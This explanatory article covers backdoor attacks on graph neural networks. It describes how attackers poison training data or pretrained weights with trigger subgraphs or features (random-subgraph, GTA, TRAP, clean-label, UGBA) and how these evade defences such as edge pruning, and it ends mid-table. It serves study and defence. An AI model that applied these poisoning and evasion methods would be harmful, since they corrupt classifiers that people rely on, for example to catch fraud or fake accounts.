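# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks and the defences against them

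## What are a graph neural network and a backdoor?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data in the form of a graph, which is a collection of things and the links between them, such as bank accounts and payments, atoms and chemical bonds, or scientific papers and citations. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns in training, usually because an attacker has tampered with the training data. The model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, a fraudster might link a few fake accounts to his own so that a model that otherwise catches fraud well labels him an "honest customer". Research on backdoors grew quickly after work on image models in 2017 and reached GNNs a few years later. Most of it consists of laboratory experiments on public datasets, so it mainly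 shows what an attacker could do and gives much less evidence about real attacks.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph has a set of nodes $V$ and a set of edges $E$, each edge linking two nodes. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each node usually also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it, and these vectors form the rows of the feature matrix $X$. A typical benchmark is Cora, a small citation graph whose nodes are 2,708 papers in seven subject classes and whose edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features that record the words in it. Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* to test the graph convolutional network (GCN), which became one of the standard GNNs.

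An ordinary neural network would classify each paper from its own row of $X$. A GNN also uses the rows of the papers linked to it, through a step called message passing. In the general form that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) sets out, every node collects a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and computes a new representation of itself from its old one and that sum. A simple version replaces the sum with an average. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, write it as

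$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(l)} \cdot \text{mean}\big(\{h_v^{(l)}\} \cup \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $l$ layers (at layer 0 it is the node's features), $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts. $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

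Suppose an account $v$ has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, and each account has two features: payments per day and disputed payments. Let $v = (2, 0)$, $a = (4, 2)$ and $b = (0, 4)$. The mean over all three is $(6/3, 6/3) = (2, 2)$. If the layer has learnt the weights $(0.5, 1)$ and outputs a suspicion score, $v$ scores $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 3$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Its own features alone would have given a score of 1. The score is higher because the mean includes the neighbours' disputed payments, although $v$ has none. Anyone who can give $v$ a new neighbour can therefore change its score.

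With a second layer, each neighbour's representation includes information from its own neighbours, so a network of $K$ layers draws on nodes up to $K$ links away. Kipf and Welling's GCN, which has two layers in most of their experiments, works almost the same way, but scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many links the two nodes have. The last layer outputs a probability for each class, and training adjusts the weights until the labelled nodes get a high probability for their correct class. This works with few labels. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora. The unlabelled papers still contribute because their features enter the averages.

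### What the models predict, and for whom

GNNs perform three main tasks. Node classification labels individual nodes in a graph, as when a social network flags fake accounts. Graph classification labels a whole graph, such as a molecule that may be toxic or harmless, and needs an extra step, called the readout, to combine all the node representations into one. Link prediction estimates whether two nodes should have an edge between them, as in friend suggestions. The same problem can often be framed as more than one of these tasks. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the first backdoor attack on GNNs, turned fake-account detection into graph classification by extracting each Twitter user, together with their followers and followees, as a separate small graph.

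In Kipf and Welling's tests, the training graph included the papers to be classified but not their labels, which is called the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent from the training graph. Hamilton and colleagues designed their model, GraphSAGE, for this case because Reddit keeps receiving new posts and YouTube new users. GraphSAGE can handle new nodes because it learns a rule for combining features that applies to any node with features and neighbours. Work on backdoors in node classification often adopts the inductive setting. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social network that uses an already trained model to classify newly enrolled users. This setting suits an attacker well because a planted rule is most useful if it also works for accounts that nobody has opened yet.

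Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes resemble each other, a tendency called homophily. Linked nodes may share a class or have similar features, and the two usually go together. Kipf and Welling note that earlier methods assumed linked nodes share a class, and warn that edges "need not necessarily encode node similarity". Dai and colleagues focus on similar features, which they measure by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Homophily can be weak in some graphs (a fraudster may deal mostly with honest customers). Where it is strong, a carelessly made trigger stands out because it links dissimilar nodes.

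### Where backdoors come from

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper on images, is the standard reference for backdoors. It describes a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out data. The dishonest trainer picks some training images at random, adds copies that carry a small mark and a false label, and trains on the enlarged set. One can picture the result as two networks, one that classifies the image and another that detects the mark and can overrule the first. But the user fixes the network's design, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs.

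Gu and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false target. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images escaped the false label. On US traffic signs, a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

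Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for three different stickers, close to the 90.0% of the network without a backdoor. But with the sticker that gave 87.1%, a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

The attacker's aims carry over to graphs with little change. Let $G_i$ be the input for example $i$: a whole graph, or, in node classification, the part of the large graph that message passing brings to node $i$. Let $a(G_i, g_i)$ be the same input with a trigger $g_i$ attached, $y_t$ the target label, $f$ a model trained on clean data and $\tilde f$ the backdoored one. The attacker wants

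$$\tilde f(a(G_i, g_i)) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde f(G_i) = f(G_i)$$

The first condition is the attack itself, and the second keeps it hidden. Definitions of the second differ slightly. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey, requires the correct label on clean inputs, while *DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence, requires the label that a clean model would have given. *DShield*'s definition seems better, since clean GNNs also make mistakes and an attacker has no reason to correct them.

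Nobody has to rewrite the training procedure for this to happen. In the usual set-up for node classification, as Dai and colleagues formulate it, the victim's own training minimises

$$\sum_{i \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G_i), y_i\big) \; + \sum_{i \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(a(G_i, g_i)), y_t\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $V_L$ is the set of properly labelled nodes and $V_P$ the set of poisoned nodes, to which the attacker has attached triggers. The loss falls when labelled nodes get their right class, and it also falls when nodes with triggers get the target label. A model with enough capacity learns both.

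### Who can do what

A threat model describes what an attacker can change and what the attacker and defender each know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in general by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The most common setup for attacks on GNNs is the one in Dai and colleagues. Before training, the attacker can attach triggers and false labels to a limited number of nodes. After training, the attacker can attach a trigger to the victim node, whose prediction they want to change. The attacker sees the training data but does not know the target model's design, so they practise on a surrogate model, a stand-in trained for the purpose. This attacker is weaker than the one in *BadNets*, who runs the training and may even set the weights by hand. Papers use terms such as "black-box"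 differently. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, use it for an attacker who knows nothing of the target model's design but can alter its training graph, whereas the survey by Yang and colleagues lists access to training data as a feature of a "grey-box" attack.

Yu and colleagues assume a defender who has obtained a graph from a third party and can examine all of it, but does not know whether it contains triggers, what they look like, how many there are or which label they target. This defender also has no verified clean examples for comparison. Zhang, Jia and colleagues allow the defender a clean validation set, which could be used to detect an attack that lowers accuracy on clean data.

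Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker can easily change labels on a social network, where many labels come from users' reports and fake accounts can supply the triggers. Three years later, Zhang, Ma and Dai called changing labels "often impractical", because experts label the data and the owner keeps the labels in a protected system. Enyan Dai is an author of both papers. Both descriptions probably fit some platforms, but the experiments use benchmark datasets, so they cannot show which is more common.

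A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. An attacker using adversarial examples changes only the test input and exploits a weakness the model already has. On graphs, this attacker usually has to compute new changes for every target, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues point out that such attacks have had limited success when the target model is unknown. A backdoor attacker does the work once, during training, and afterwards only has to attach the trigger. Tampering with training data does not always create a backdoor, since some poisoning attacks use no trigger and simply make the trained model less accurate.

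A drop in accuracy on marked inputs can combine the effect of the mark itself with the effect of a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues tested a traffic-sign network without a backdoor on signs with a yellow square, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a network with a backdoor that sent marked signs to random wrong classes fell to 1.3%. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the drop, but we know this only because they also tested the network without one.

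### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test examples, not truly of the target class, that the model assigns to the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\big|\{i : y_i \neq y_t,\ \tilde f(a(G_i, g_i)) = y_t\}\big|}{\big|\{i : y_i \neq y_t\}\big|}$$

Without this exclusion, a trigger that did nothing would score 50% on a perfect classifier with two equally large classes. Even with the exclusion, a useless trigger rarely scores exactly zero, because clean models misclassify some examples as the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test examples that the model classifies correctly. Both figures are needed to judge an attack, because a model that outputs the target label for everything has a perfect ASR but would never pass a check of its clean accuracy.

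The poisoning rate measures how much the attacker had to change. Yu and colleagues define it as $|V_P| / |V_L|$, the number of poisoned nodes divided by the number of labelled nodes. For graph classification, it is the share of training graphs that carry a trigger. Many papers report only a count, which is hard to compare. For example, Zhang, Ma and Dai poison between 100 and 300 labelled nodes of a single class in Pubmed, a citation graph with three classes. Kipf and Welling's rule of 20 labels per class would give Pubmed only 60 labelled nodes, so the two papers must use very different training sets that are both called Pubmed.

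In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples come from other classes and the attacker relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts triggers only on examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Clean-label attacks are harder to notice but also harder to carry out, because the model can learn to recognise the poisoned examples from their genuine features without relying much on the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai tested four earlier attacks on Pubmed in the clean-label setting, three of which they had to adapt from the dirty-label setting. With 100 poisoned nodes, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 22.2% to 71.1%, and tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed each attack's rate by less than one percentage point. They describe all of these results as poor, though the highest rate might still be enough for an attacker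 such as a fraudster trying to get past a filter.

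## How is a trigger planted in a model that labels whole graphs?

In a model that labels whole graphs, a small trigger can have little effect on the readout, which combines all the nodes. If the readout takes an average, three altered nodes in a graph of 60 contribute only a twentieth of the result. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways around this. The attacker can rewire a few nodes and also change their features, change the features of a few nodes a lot without rewiring, or change the features of many nodes a little. The first published attack, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, only rewires nodes and uses fairly large triggers.

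### A random subgraph as the trigger

The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker draws a small random graph with $t$ nodes. This is the trigger.
2. In each training graph they want to poison, they pick $t$ nodes at random, match them at random to the trigger's nodes, and replace the links among them with the trigger's links. Links to the rest of the graph stay as they were.
3. They change the label of each poisoned graph to the target label.
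4. The victim trains a model on the whole dataset in the ordinary way.
5. At test time, the attacker rewires $t$ nodes of their own graph to match the same trigger.

Four parameters describe the attack. Trigger size, $t$, is the number of nodes in the trigger. Trigger density is the share of node pairs in the trigger that are linked, which is $\rho = 2e / (t(t-1))$ for a trigger with $e$ links. The synthesis method is the procedure for generating the random graph. Poisoning intensity is another name for the poisoning rate.

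For example, a trigger with 5 nodes has 10 pairs of nodes, so a density of 0.8 means 8 links. The default synthesis method, the Erdős–Rényi model, links each pair independently with probability 0.8, so 8 is only the average. About 30% of draws have exactly 8 links, and about 11% have all 10. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid fully linked triggers because a defender could search for them, but the method sometimes produces one when the trigger is this small.

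Zhang and colleagues also tried two methods that imitate real networks. The small-world model starts from a ring of nodes linked to their near neighbours and then moves some of the links at random. Preferential attachment adds nodes one at a time and favours links to nodes that already have many. At a density of 0.4, Erdős–Rényi triggers had higher success rates than both on all three test datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the more natural triggers resemble parts of clean graphs, which makes it harder for the model to tie them to the target label. This is plausible, but their small-world triggers were not very natural either, because they moved each link with probability 0.8, which left little of the ring.

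### Results on Bitcoin, Twitter and COLLAB

The Bitcoin dataset has 658 graphs, each made of one transaction and the transactions that exchanged money with it, and the model labels each graph licit or illicit. Twitter has 1,481 graphs of genuine and fake users, and COLLAB has 5,000 graphs of physicists and their co-authors, labelled by field. The target label was "licit" on Bitcoin and "genuine" on Twitter. Each node's only feature was its number of links, so rewiring a node also changed its feature.

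By default, the trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph, a density of 0.8 and a poisoning intensity of 5%. On Twitter, that is a 13-node trigger in about 49 of the 987 training graphs. The model was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' representations instead of averaging them. Zhang and colleagues measured how many test graphs from other classes received the target label, with the trigger in the training graphs, the test graphs, both or neither:

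| Where the trigger was | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The result is clearest on Twitter, where about 47 of the 245 fake users in the test set pass as genuine with a clean model, and about 200 pass with the backdoored model and the trigger. On COLLAB, the success rate of 75% overstates the backdoor's own effect. The trigger raises the rate from 25% to 52% even when the model is clean, which is about half of the total rise. Zhang and colleagues explain that rewiring makes the model less accurate, and that its mistakes on COLLAB tend to favour the target label because that class has the most training graphs.

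Accuracy on clean graphs fell by two or three percentage points, from 73% to 70% on Bitcoin, 71% to 69% on Twitter and 78% to 75% on COLLAB. The models were not very accurate even before the attack. On Twitter, where the two classes are almost equally large, guessing would give about 50%.

Larger triggers worked better. On Twitter, a trigger with 30% as many nodes as the average graph gave an attack success rate of 90%, with an accuracy loss of 0.03. The average Twitter graph has 63 nodes, so this trigger has about 19, with links between about 137 of the 171 possible pairs. At the average density of 0.523, 19 random nodes already have about 89 links among them. To match the trigger, the attacker would have to add about 65 links and delete about 18, in a graph with roughly 1,000 links. A fraudster who controls 19 of the accounts around his own could do this, but he could hardly control who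 follows whom among strangers. If a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, the attack replaces the whole graph with the trigger.

Such a trigger is still hard to find by its density alone. Zhang and colleagues used a method that searched for the densest subgraph of the same size as the default trigger. It found the trigger in 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the COLLAB graphs. Removing the dense subgraphs it found left the attack's success rate on Twitter at 77% and cut clean accuracy to 58%. The trigger can therefore evade this search, but it changes many links, which a platform could notice in other ways, such as by checking when the accounts made them.

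### What the model seems to learn

The model probably learns a loose pattern, such as an unusually dense patch or a shift in the number of links per node, rather than one particular subgraph. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for every graph in the Twitter dataset, keeping its size and density the same, the success rate was 81%, against 82% with a single fixed trigger. They suggest that the random triggers are structurally similar and may even be identical apart from the order of the nodes, but with 13 nodes, two random draws are almost never identical in that sense.

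Their test of graph density supports the same conclusion. They deleted links from the Twitter graphs to vary the average density from 0.1 to 0.5, and used a trigger with a density of 0.3. The success rate tended to fall as the graphs became denser, but it also dipped when the graphs had the same density as the trigger.

Where the trigger was placed mattered a lot on Twitter and little elsewhere. On Twitter, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with random nodes, 68% with the nodes that had the most links, 55% with those that had the fewest, and 28% with an already dense group of nodes. The dense group may have done badly because putting a dense trigger there changes few links. On COLLAB, all four choices gave success rates between 74% and 76%.

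According to Dong and colleagues, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) based their trigger on the output of GNNExplainer, an explanation tool that searches for the small subgraph and the node features that most influence a model's prediction. Dong and colleagues object that these triggers still follow a fixed pattern and are designed with too little attention to the node features.

### Graph Backdoor: a trigger made for each graph

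The graph trojaning attack (GTA), introduced in *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), replaces the fixed trigger with a trigger generator, a small neural network that produces a different trigger for each graph. GTA also changes how the model is trained. In their survey, Yang and colleagues treat these as the two main differences from the attack with a random subgraph.

The attacker in GTA is also more powerful. They alter the weights of a pre-trained GNN and publish it. A victim then downloads the model, adds a classifier and continues training on their own task. The attacker does not know which classifier the victim will use, but has a small sample of the task's data, usually 1%.

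To attack a graph $G$, GTA replaces a small subgraph with a trigger of the same size. Its trigger generator first computes an encoding for each node of the subgraph from the node's features and surroundings, giving more weight to more important neighbours. To build the trigger, it then links two nodes if their encodings, after a learnt transformation, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and computes new features for each node from its encoding.

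GTA's generator produces a trigger based on the subgraph it will replace, but the subgraph to replace should be the one most like the trigger, meaning the one that needs the fewest links added or deleted to match it. Because each choice depends on the other, Xi and colleagues start from a random subgraph and alternate between generating the trigger and choosing the subgraph, by default for three rounds.

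The generator and the model also depend on each other, since a good trigger for one set of weights may be a poor one for another. Xi and colleagues write this as a two-level optimisation:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g),\, g\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(g) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta,\, g)$$

Here $g$ is the trigger and $\theta$ the model's weights. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is the average distance between the model's representations of graphs from other classes that contain the trigger and its representations of clean graphs from the target class. When this loss is small, almost any simple classifier on top will give both groups the same label, so the attacker does not need to know the classifier. The retention loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is the average distance between the altered model's and the original model's representations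 of clean graphs, and keeping it small preserves normal behaviour.

Optimizing the trigger and the model together exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the trigger. GTA instead alternates between updating the model's weights with the trigger generator fixed and updating the generator, using the weights the model would have after one more update. It occasionally retrains the model fully to correct errors that build up from this approximation.

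The printed formula for $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ in graph classification contains no trigger, and the original weights already make it zero. Followed literally, the procedure would leave the model unchanged and only search for triggers that already fool it, which would be adversarial examples. However, Xi and colleagues describe training the model on the current trigger, so the formula is probably incomplete.

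### How well fitted triggers work

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two versions that use the same trigger for every graph. The simpler one is a complete subgraph whose nodes all share one optimised set of features. In the other, the attacker optimises the links and each node's features separately. All three had triggers of three nodes, and the attacker had 1% of the data. An arrow in the table means that the model was pre-trained on one dataset and then used on another:

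| Task | Complete subgraph | Optimised fixed trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinMal (Windows programs) | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Toxicant → AIDS (molecules) | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| AIDS → Toxicant (molecules) | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| ChEMBL → Toxicant (molecules) | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |

On these four tasks, GTA lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. In the last row, the attacks targeted a public model that other researchers had pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. Even with 0.2% of the Toxicant data, or about 21 molecules, GTA reached 92.5% on this model, against 78.8% for the optimised fixed trigger.

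Xi and colleagues think fitted triggers do better because they exploit each graph's structure and features. Fitted triggers also leave no common pattern for a defender to look for. The comparison by Xi and colleagues supports their explanation fairly well, because the fixed triggers were optimised too. But their tables do not show how often the same triggers fool the original model, which Zhang and colleagues report in the third row of their test, so we cannot tell how much of the success is due to the backdoor.

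A trigger of three nodes was enough on WinMal, where the average graph has 606 nodes, compared with the 13 or 19 needed on Twitter. But the attacker could change every feature of those three nodes. Xi and colleagues also admit that it is hard to verify whether an altered molecular graph corresponds to any real compound.

They did check this problem for Android apps, where the graph records which parts of a program call which others. They allowed only changes that keep an app working: adding calls that do nothing, and raising the counts of 15 kinds of instruction. With both kinds of change, the success rate was 96.2%, compared with 100% without the restrictions. With added calls alone, it was 94.3%, compared with 97.2%. They then installed altered apps on a device and confirmed that they still ran. This is much better evidence of a practical attack than a success rate on abstract graphs. However,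 the dataset had only 211 apps, and they concede that a defender might find and remove the useless calls by decompiling the app.

### Changing a few links with no fixed pattern

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on how much GTA's success depends on control of the model's weights. It compares GTA and the random-subgraph attack with TRAP, the attack it introduces, when all three can only poison the training data.

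TRAP has no subgraph to insert. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN on clean data, picks some graphs from other classes and gives them the target label. For each pair of nodes $u$ and $v$, they compute the gradient $\nabla_{uv}$, which estimates how the surrogate's loss on the new label would change if the link between them became stronger. The score for changing that pair is

$$S(u,v) = \nabla_{uv} \cdot (2a_{uv} - 1)$$

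where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it does not. Suppose an existing link has a gradient of 0.3 and a missing link has one of −0.5. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so adding the missing link comes first and deleting the existing one second. TRAP makes the changes with the highest scores, five per graph by default.

With 5% of the data poisoned and a GCN as the victim, the success rates on FRANKENSTEIN, a set of molecules, were 96.0% for TRAP, 94.3% for GTA and 83.6% for the random subgraph. On WinMal, they were 75.9%, 11.8% and 49.1%. GTA's fall from 100% to 11.8% on WinMal suggests that its triggers often need a model prepared for them, though the two groups also trained their models differently. Against other kinds of GNN, TRAP's success rate on WinMal was between 61% and 72%.

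The comparison puts the random subgraph at a disadvantage because all the triggers had only five nodes. That is under 1% of an average WinMal graph, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 20%. Trigger size cannot fully explain the low success rate, though, because on a set of fingerprint graphs, where five nodes are more than half of the average graph, the rate was still only 29.6%.

TRAP's own figures also warrant caution, because its changes are the ones that push a clean surrogate towards the target label, and a clean victim model might respond to them in the same way. The FRANKENSTEIN models were also weak. GraphSAGE, on which TRAP reached 100%, classified only 59% of the molecules correctly without a backdoor.

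### Correct labels and plausible features

The attacks described so far are all dirty-label attacks. *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Xu and Picek, 2022) tested a clean-label attack on whole graphs, using Erdős–Rényi triggers. The attack poisoned 10% of the training graphs and used the usual trigger settings, a size of 20% of the average graph's size and a density of 0.8. On NCI1, a set of chemical compounds screened for activity against cancer cells, the success rate was 98.5% with a GCN and 97.6% with a GIN. On MUTAG, a set of molecules that may cause mutations, it was 87.8% with a GCN and 84.9% with a GIN. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

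This success is surprising, because the same simple approach had failed on images, where the model could learn the class largely without the trigger. Xu and Picek suggest that a GNN recognises a class by certain substructures and learns the trigger as another one. If so, it is odd that clean-label attacks on single nodes in Pubmed did so much worse. The trigger may work better here because it makes up a fifth of the graph and so gives a strong signal, but the experiments did not vary its size.

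Keeping the labels of poisoned graphs correct does not hide the links inserted into them. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) criticises earlier clean-label attacks for adding dense subgraphs or highly connected nodes, which a defender can easily detect, and proposes an attack that avoids such changes.

The attack by Dong and colleagues also leaves the links unchanged. It picks a fixed share of the nodes at random and changes only their features. It starts from the average value of each feature in the graph and raises it as far as three constraints allow. The cosine similarity between the altered graph's features and the original ones must stay above a chosen threshold. Each value must lie within the range found in the data, and it must be of the right type, so that an atomic number stays a whole number.

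Dong and colleagues give the example of a molecule of ten atoms, whose features are atomic number, valence and two position coordinates. The attack alters two atoms and gives both an atomic number of 6, which makes them carbon. The similarity is 0.7033, just above the threshold of 0.7. But both atoms also receive the same coordinates, which puts them in the same place. A chemist would reject this molecule at once, although each value passes its own check. Dong and colleagues report a success rate above 94% even against randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over randomly thinned copies of the graph.

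### Several triggers in one model

All these attacks have a single target label. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) plant several triggers in one model, each with its own target label, so that the attacker can choose which wrong label the model gives at test time. They argue that replacing parts of a graph works badly for this because it damages the original structure and the triggers interfere with each other. BadImplant instead adds each trigger as new nodes linked to the graph and keeps all the original links. For each target label, the attacker poisons an equal number of graphs from each of the other classes.

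Khan and colleagues report high success rates for every target label, on five datasets and four kinds of GNN, with little loss of clean accuracy. These rates may overstate the attack's success. They describe inserting each trigger into the entire clean test set, which would include graphs that already belong to the target class, so even a useless trigger would score highly.

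## How is a trigger planted beside single nodes in one large graph?

When a model labels whole graphs, a trigger in one training graph leaves the other graphs untouched. In node classification, all the examples are in the same graph, so a trigger beside one node enters the calculation for every node within reach of message passing. The attacker therefore risks lowering the model's accuracy on nodes they did not target. Yu and colleagues consider attacks on single nodes harder to defend against because normal and poisoned nodes are connected.

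An attacker can link new nodes to the victim node or rewrite the features of nodes that already exist. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) describes the addition of $s$ new nodes to a graph of $n$ nodes as

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & C^\top \\ C & B \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ F \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $B$ records the links among the new nodes, $C$ their links to existing nodes, and $F$ their features. For a three-node trigger with one link to a paper in Cora, $C$ has 3 rows, 2,708 columns and a single 1. The original $A$ and $X$ stay unchanged inside the larger matrices.

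### From attachment to prediction

Suppose $v$ is a Cora paper on genetic algorithms and the target label is "theory". To keep the arithmetic short, let each paper have two features instead of 1,433. The first is 1 if the paper contains the word "population", and the second is 1 if it contains a certain rare word. Paper $v$ has the features $(1, 0)$, and so do its two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, which have no other links. The attacker adds three nodes, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, each with the features $(1, 1)$. They link $t_1$ to $v$, and $t_2$ and $t_3$ to $t_1$.

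The model has two layers, and each layer averages a node with its neighbours. In the first layer, $v$ becomes the mean of $v$, $a$, $b$ and $t_1$, which is $(1, 0.25)$. Node $t_1$ becomes the mean of itself, $t_2$, $t_3$ and $v$, which is $(1, 0.75)$, while $a$ and $b$ stay at $(1, 0)$. The second layer averages these four results, so $v$ ends at $(1, 0.25)$ instead of the $(1, 0)$ it would have reached without the trigger.

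Let the score for "genetic algorithms" be the first number and the score for "theory" be the second number times a weight $w$. In a clean model with $w = 1$, the scores are 1 and 0.25, and $v$ keeps its correct label. Few genuine papers contain the rare word, so a much larger $w$ would hardly affect the model's accuracy on clean papers. Training on poisoned nodes increases $w$ because using the rare word is the easiest way to fit their false label. With $w = 6$, "theory" scores 1.5 and becomes the predicted label, with a probability of 62%. Without the trigger, "theory" scores 0 and its probability is 27%, so the model looks normal.

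The trigger also affects $a$, which the attacker did not modify. In the second layer, $a$ is averaged with $v$ and ends at $(1, 0.125)$, which raises the probability of "theory" from 27% to 44%. With $w = 10$, the model would mislabel $a$ as well.

If $v$ had ten such neighbours instead of two, its second number would be only 0.07, "theory" would score 0.42, and the attack would fail. A small trigger has less effect on a node with many neighbours, much as it has less effect on the readout of a large graph.

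### UGBA: triggers that resemble the victim

Dai and colleagues designed UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) after finding two weaknesses in earlier attacks. First, the attacks needed many poisoned nodes. On OGB-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 computer science papers in 40 classes, GTA succeeded 37% of the time with 80 poisoned nodes and 95% of the time with 2,400. The random-subgraph attack succeeded less than 0.1% of the time with 80. Second, the triggers linked dissimilar nodes. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 10% of edges with the lowest cosine similarity, GTA's success rate with 2,400 poisoned nodes fell from 94.8% to 1.4%.

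To save on poisoned nodes, UGBA chooses them in four steps:

1. The attacker trains a GCN on the labelled nodes and uses it to compute a representation $h_i$ and a predicted class for every unlabelled node.
2. For each class except the target class, they sort the nodes into $K$ clusters with similar representations.
3. They give each node a score based on its distance from the centre of its cluster, $h_c$, and its number of links.
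4. They take the same number of nodes from each cluster and give them the target label.

The score is

$$m(v_i) = \lVert h_i - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i)$$

where $\deg(v_i)$ is the number of links and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. A node near the centre is typical of many others, so a model that learns to obey the trigger there will probably obey it on similar nodes. Dai and colleagues avoid nodes with many links because the harm from a false label would spread to the neighbours and might lower clean accuracy enough for someone to notice.

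According to the paper, the attacker should choose the nodes with the highest scores, but this must be a slip, since by its own reasoning the lowest scores are better. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a node at distance 0.4 with 2 links scores 0.6, and a node at distance 0.1 with 12 links scores 1.3, so UGBA should choose the first.

UGBA's trigger generator is a small ordinary neural network. From the victim node's own features, it computes the features of the trigger nodes and the links among them. To keep these nodes similar to the victim, Dai and colleagues require every edge that the attack adds to have a cosine similarity of at least $T$. They turn this requirement into a penalty that training can reduce:

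$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v_i \in V} \ \sum_{(j,k) \in E_i} \max\big(0,\ T - \text{sim}(j, k)\big)$$

where $E_i$ contains the edges inside the trigger for node $i$ and the edge that attaches it. In the Cora example, the cosine similarity of $v$ and $t_1$ is 0.71 and that of the trigger nodes to each other is 1, so with $T = 0.5$ there is no penalty. If $t_1$ had the features $(0, 1)$, its similarity to $v$ would be 0 and that edge would add 0.5.

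The generator also has to fool the model. Since the attacker does not know the real one, they use a surrogate GCN with weights $\theta_s$. The full problem for the generator's weights $\theta_g$ is

$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \mathcal{L}_g\big(\theta_s^*, \theta_g\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_c(\theta_g) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta_s^* = \arg\min_{\theta_s} \mathcal{L}_s(\theta_s, \theta_g)$$

$\mathcal{L}_s$ is the victim's ordinary training loss on labelled and poisoned nodes, $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the surrogate's loss on the target label when every node has a trigger, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Like GTA, UGBA approximates the solution by training the two networks alternately, updating the surrogate five times for each update of the generator. On OGB-arxiv, the whole procedure took 42 seconds on one graphics card.

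Dai and colleagues used three-node triggers to attack three kinds of GNN: a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows success rates averaged over the three GNNs. Flickr is a graph of images, with edges between images that share properties such as location.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | GTA after edge pruning | UGBA after edge pruning |
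|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.3% | 97.0% | 17.6% | 98.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 86.6% | 92.3% | 28.1% | 92.9% |
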